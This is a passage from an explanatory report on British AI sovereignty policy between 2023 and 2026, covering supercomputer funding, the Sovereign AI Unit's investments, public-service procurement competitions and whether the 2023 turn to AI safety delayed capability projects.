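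DSIT said the previous government had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. This can happen when a minister announces a project years before the bills arrive, leaving the Treasury to find the money later. Conservatives have repeatedly disputed DSIT's account, as Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025) noted. The dispute is over whether the Edinburgh plan was unfunded from the start or Labour chose to cut a project it could have kept.

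Coveney and Highfield argued in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024) that the country needed a long-term vision that "transcends political whim". The policy changed again ten months later, in June 2025. Starmer promised an extra £1 billion to increase Britain's AI computing power twentyfold, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, confirmed up to £750 million for Edinburgh, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. The Edinburgh funding was £50 million less than the sum Labour had cancelled.

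EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, announced in *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025) that the machine will stand at the university's Advanced Computing Facility. In January 2026 the government was still calling it the "next" national supercomputer, so the project was not running almost three years after ministers announced it in March 2023.

Isambard-AI fared better, opening in Bristol in July 2025, 28 months after the Budget that promised the AI Research Resource. The taskforce had helped to establish the supercomputer, so it is the only capability project from 2023 that Hogarth's team can claim to have advanced. The government also planned a sixfold increase in the capacity of Cambridge's supercomputing site by spring 2026, and earmarked up to £250 million for cloud computing. In total, it had committed £2 billion to reach the twentyfold target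 by 2030.

British start-ups, as well as academics, can now use Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes awards of up to a million GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour. A million GPU hours would run 1,000 chips for about six weeks. At an assumed price of £2 to £3 an hour, the same time on a commercial cloud would cost £2–3 million. That is generous for a young company, but less than a tenth of the £32–80 million that Epoch's estimate implied for renting the compute to train one large language model in 2023.

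### The model that ministers did not order

There is no public sign that any British government had commissioned a national language model by December 2026. Sunak's government decided in spring 2024 not to develop one for the time being. Labour's ministers talked about sovereignty far more often than Sunak's had, but they usually meant companies, chips and computing capacity.

In December 2025, MPs on the Commons science committee asked Kendall to define sovereign AI capability, assess how much of it Britain had and explain how to measure it. In her letter of 18 December, she defined it as "ensuring the UK has what it needs to become a global leader in AI", which she said meant having the infrastructure to develop and run AI systems, and helping promising British companies to compete with established ones. She listed the government's spending, but did not assess Britain's current position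 or say how to measure progress. Parliament therefore still could not tell how much sovereign capability the government wanted or when it would have enough, two and a half years after ministers had used the word "sovereign".

Kendall (2026) was more precise the following April in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to a defence think tank. She said AI sovereignty meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities", and rejected the idea that Britain should build everything itself. Britain would keep buying the best foreign technology, but would also try to make something other countries could not do without. She proposed to do this by supporting more British AI companies and working with other middle-sized powers.

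The government can use this to choose what to pay for. A British chip design that American data centres need would give ministers some influence over the United States, whereas a British chatbot slightly worse than ChatGPT would give them none. But that influence would do less for a hospital that lost access to a foreign model. It might eventually persuade the American government to restore the service, but the hospital would need a substitute the same day.

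Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, put more weight on ownership. He told entrepreneurs that Britain needed to own more technology before it could demand more influence over it (Narayan, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, 2026). In October he said the country could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Both statements are compatible with a national model, but neither commits the government to one.

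The nearest thing to the "BritGPT" of 2023 is a private project. In June 2026 Cosine, a British AI company about three years old, announced Lumen Sovereign, which it called Britain's first sovereign frontier model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that 11 organisations, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems, had signed memoranda of understanding to help design the model. Cosine planned to train it on Isambard-AI, where the government had given the company computing time two months earlier.

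Blair and Hague had wanted the state to buy sovereign systems from a consortium of AI companies. Cosine has instead assembled a consortium of possible customers, with the state contributing compute. A memorandum of understanding does not usually oblige anyone to buy anything, so the big names' involvement is evidence of interest rather than sales. The word "frontier" is also doubtful. If Cosine gets no more than the usual maximum of a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, it could not train a rival to the leading American models from scratch, though it could adapt an existing open model for banks and defence companies. That may well satisfy these customers, who are drawn to Cosine mainly because its software runs entirely on their own machines.

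The government does not own a model, but it has bought some protection against losing a supplier. In December 2026 it gave Doubleword, a London company founded by university researchers, a £2 million contract to run leading open-weight models for government on British infrastructure for 18 months. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and run a copy. A separate £3.1 million contract with the defence company Arondite will let the armed forces replace one supplier's AI model with another's without rebuilding the systems underneath, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

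These contracts cost £5.1 million in total, a very low price for the protection they provide. They continue Donelan's 2024 plan to rely on open models, so the copies in Britain will gradually fall behind if foreign developers stop publishing new ones. Being able to change supplier also helps only while another good supplier is willing to sell.

### How sovereignty returned as policy

Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. A year later, the government said it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions, which it grouped under infrastructure and skills, the use of AI in services and businesses, and "homegrown AI". The last of these revived the aim that Sunak's ministers had left in DSIT without a named leader or its own budget.

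In 2025 Labour created a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to spend. Early on, it put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that is building a dataset for drug discovery, and supported a £5 million fellowship for scientists who use AI. In October 2024 Lord Tarassenko had urged ministers to give British companies "privileged access to our sovereign data assets", as The Stack reported, and OpenBind is a small step in that direction.

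The Unit began investing in companies in April 2026. James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital, chairs it. According to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, it can offer a start-up:

- money in return for shares
- up to a million GPU hours on public supercomputers
- visa decisions within one working day, with the first ten visas for researchers free of charge
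- help with getting government data, contracts and regulatory approval

Kendall (2026) said in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* that an investment committee chooses the companies "free from political interference". By then the Unit had also signed five deals giving it a right of first refusal, which lets it invest before others when a company next raises money. This was a sensible return for free computing time, because the public can share in a company's success without the Unit having to guess at the start which companies will succeed.

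The Unit bought its first shares in Callosum, whose software makes different kinds of computer chip work together. It gave computing time to six other companies: Cosine, Doubleword, Prima Mente, Cursive, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Their subjects include brain disease, industrial microbes and simulated worlds. Later that month it invested in Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, one of the leading scientists behind DeepMind.

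It also offered grants for datasets and automated laboratories. The US International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), a notice for American exporters, gives their size as $1.3 million to $12 million, or about £1–9 million. The notice suggests that foreign firms expected to share in the business the programme would create.

Three more investments followed in November. The Unit backed Potential Sciences, which designs medicines by calculating from the laws of physics, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*. It also helped fund Agon, a defence company with a "virtual battlefield" for training and testing military AI. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*.

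The third company, Fractile, designs AI chips in London and Bristol. It raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The government did not disclose how much it invested, but the Cabinet Office says the Unit typically invests £1–10 million. An investment of £10 million would be at most 2 per cent of the total raised and would buy about 0.2 per cent of the company. Other investors included CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company.

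A shareholder with 0.2 per cent cannot stop a foreign takeover, the danger Girolami and Wooldridge pointed out in 2023. The British Business Bank also invested in Fractile, so the state's combined stake is larger. But the Unit's normal investments are too small to keep a company of that size British. Such investments matter more to a start-up that has not yet found its first customers.

To help chip companies, the government also promised to spend up to £100 million on British AI chips once they meet a set standard of performance, which gives a designer a likely customer before the product is finished. Kendall said that winning 5 per cent of a future trillion-dollar market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. That is simple multiplication rather than a forecast, but it shows how official ambitions had changed since 2023, when Camrose doubted that designing specialised chips would ever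 be a very large business for Britain.

### The same £100 million, spent differently

On 31 August 2026 ministers again announced £100 million to get AI into public services. Under the scheme, departments set problems and companies compete for contracts to develop solutions, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

| | April 2023 | August 2026 |
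|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the money | "Foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" | Developing and testing technology for named public problems |
| Main intended beneficiary | Public services, and the British economy in general | British AI start-ups and smaller companies |
| Control | The taskforce | The Sovereign AI team, with departments and independent experts |
| Ownership of the results | Not specified | Companies keep their intellectual property |
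| Timetable | First pilots within six months | First contracts after three months |

The new scheme pays for what the government calls demonstrator-stage technology, which has left the laboratory but has not yet been proven in normal use. Ordinary procurement is for products that already work. Departments pay part of the price in advance where necessary, because a start-up with a good product may still lack the cash, turnover or track record to win a public contract. The company can then sell the finished product to anyone.

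Taxpayers bear much of the risk but do not own what they have paid for. A successful company could also move abroad or be sold to a foreign buyer, taking the intellectual property with it. The government accepts this because it hopes to create companies that can grow on their own. If the government kept the rights, it would own prototypes with nobody to improve them, and founders would have less reason to apply.

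The first four competitions covered productivity in the NHS, more efficient computing, AI for the armed forces, and the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The work on agent security might have belonged to Hogarth's taskforce, although its government partner is the National Cyber Security Centre. Companies can now get money meant for British capability by working on safety, which Donelan counted as a capability in 2023.

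The scheme is close to what the AI Council proposed in December 2022, except that the Council wanted the contracts to go to British-owned companies. Companies that Sovereign AI supports need only a meaningful presence in Britain, which can mean that their founders, leaders, headquarters or a large share of their staff are based there. Odyssey, for example, has British founders and a British research team but also operates in California.

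In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £80 million to the scheme, bringing it to £180 million. The first contracts, with Arondite and Doubleword, accounted for less than 3 per cent of that total, and neither was for the NHS. The next round was due to open on 7 December, according to the Cabinet Office. It was too early to judge whether the scheme would improve public services, but the first contracts had followed its announcement in half the time that ministers had allowed in 2023 for their first pilots.

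### Critics of the present policy

The most common complaint is that the government is still spending too little on British companies. In *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, Koopman (2026) reported a warning that Britain would end up buying AI rather than making it unless ministers urgently invested in domestic firms. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, said the country risked "becoming a vassal state", according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). UKAI's members would receive some of any extra spending, but the sums in that Budget partly support the complaint.

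techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counted more than £415 million for AI security and £140 million for Sovereign AI. The AI Security Institute alone got £120 million. techUK approved of the money for the institute, but called the amount for Sovereign AI "modest by global AI investment standards". The balance looks less lopsided once one includes the £2 billion for compute, most of which will help researchers and companies rather than safety testers.

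The government gave £165 million to the largest security project, the National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies provide all of it, their contribution will be worth more than everything the Budget added to Sovereign AI. The project needs the best models available, and buying them from American companies is consistent with Kendall's definition of sovereignty, but it leaves Britain dependent on two foreign suppliers for an important part of its national security.

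Others think coordination is a bigger problem than money. ai@cam's *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025), which presents a Cambridge report, argued that the government paid for computing and research without arranging for public services to use the results, and that competition policy should stop a few suppliers from dominating the market. The procurement scheme has since partly addressed the first criticism by making departments early customers. It does nothing about competition policy, and £180 million is a small share of the billions the state spends each year on products and services.

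The closure of DSIT in July 2026 made coordination harder in some ways because, although Narayan now attends Cabinet, several departments share DSIT's old responsibilities. The founder of Prem AI, an AI supplier, raised this concern in TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*. He also pointed out that a hospital can keep all its records in a British data centre and still depend on the only supplier able to run or change its software. He would judge sovereignty by whether the hospital understands its system and could keep it running if the contract ended. This test suits his company, which sells such systems, but it is more useful than Kendall's definition because a hospital manager could apply it.

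The Cabinet Office now houses the AI Security Institute and announces Sovereign AI's investments. The two halves of the taskforce's work are therefore closer than they have been since November 2023, although each has its own staff and budget.

### Whether the 2023 change caused the delay

The turn to safety was the main reason the taskforce had started no pilots by October. Hogarth chose to deal with AI's dangers first, spent the autumn preparing for the summit and recruited people who knew how to test frontier models. A chair who cared mainly about public services could probably have started something small by then, even after a late appointment in June. The loss was limited, because the government soon created the Incubator for AI and individual departments ran their own projects. Hospitals and councils also need years of work on data, staff training and old computer systems to adopt AI,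 and an earlier pilot would not have changed that.

The turn to safety cannot explain the delay to the supercomputers. Ministers promised £500 million more for compute in November 2023, five months after that turn, and Hogarth's team was helping with Isambard-AI at the time. The setback came in August 2024, when Labour, looking for savings, cut £1.3 billion from computing but kept the safety institute. This is weak evidence that the government again chose safety over capability, because the institute's budget for two years was £100 million, and closing it would have saved only a thirteenth as much.

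The 2024 election and the state of the public finances explain this delay much better. Labour said its reason was money, and it reversed the decision when it set longer-term spending plans in 2025. If DSIT was right that nobody had allocated the original funding, Sunak's government shares the blame, but for poor budgeting rather than its interest in AI safety.

A national model was unlikely even without the change. Ministers had never promised one, and £100 million would not have kept one competitive for long. Epoch AI estimates that training costs at the frontier grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, which is almost 14 times over three years (2.4³ ≈ 13.8). If that rate continued, a training run that cost £32–80 million in 2023 would cost about £440 million to £1.1 billion in 2026. Even at the lower figure, a single model would use most of the Sovereign AI Unit's original £500 million and might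 be out of date within a year.

A frontier model trained in 2023 would be of little use now, so Britain did not miss a bargain by not training one. But a smaller model for the NHS, of the sort Dame Wendy Hall wanted, would have been affordable, and the health service would by now have had several years of experience with it. The taskforce was the obvious body to consider the idea, and Hall had expected it to do so. When ministers turned the taskforce towards safety, they did not ask anyone else with comparable money or access to the Prime Minister to consider the idea.

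British AI companies probably lost the most time. From November 2023 until Labour created the Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, nobody with authority like Hogarth's on safety had the job of backing them. The change of direction contributed to this gap, but Sunak disliked "picking winners" and probably would not have approved a state fund that buys shares in start-ups. He might have accepted something like the 2026 procurement scheme, which lets companies compete to solve a department's problem and fits easily within the plan he announced in April 2023. Ministers could have opened such a scheme in 2023, while Hogarth built his safety team, if they had put someone else in charge of it and given it its own budget.
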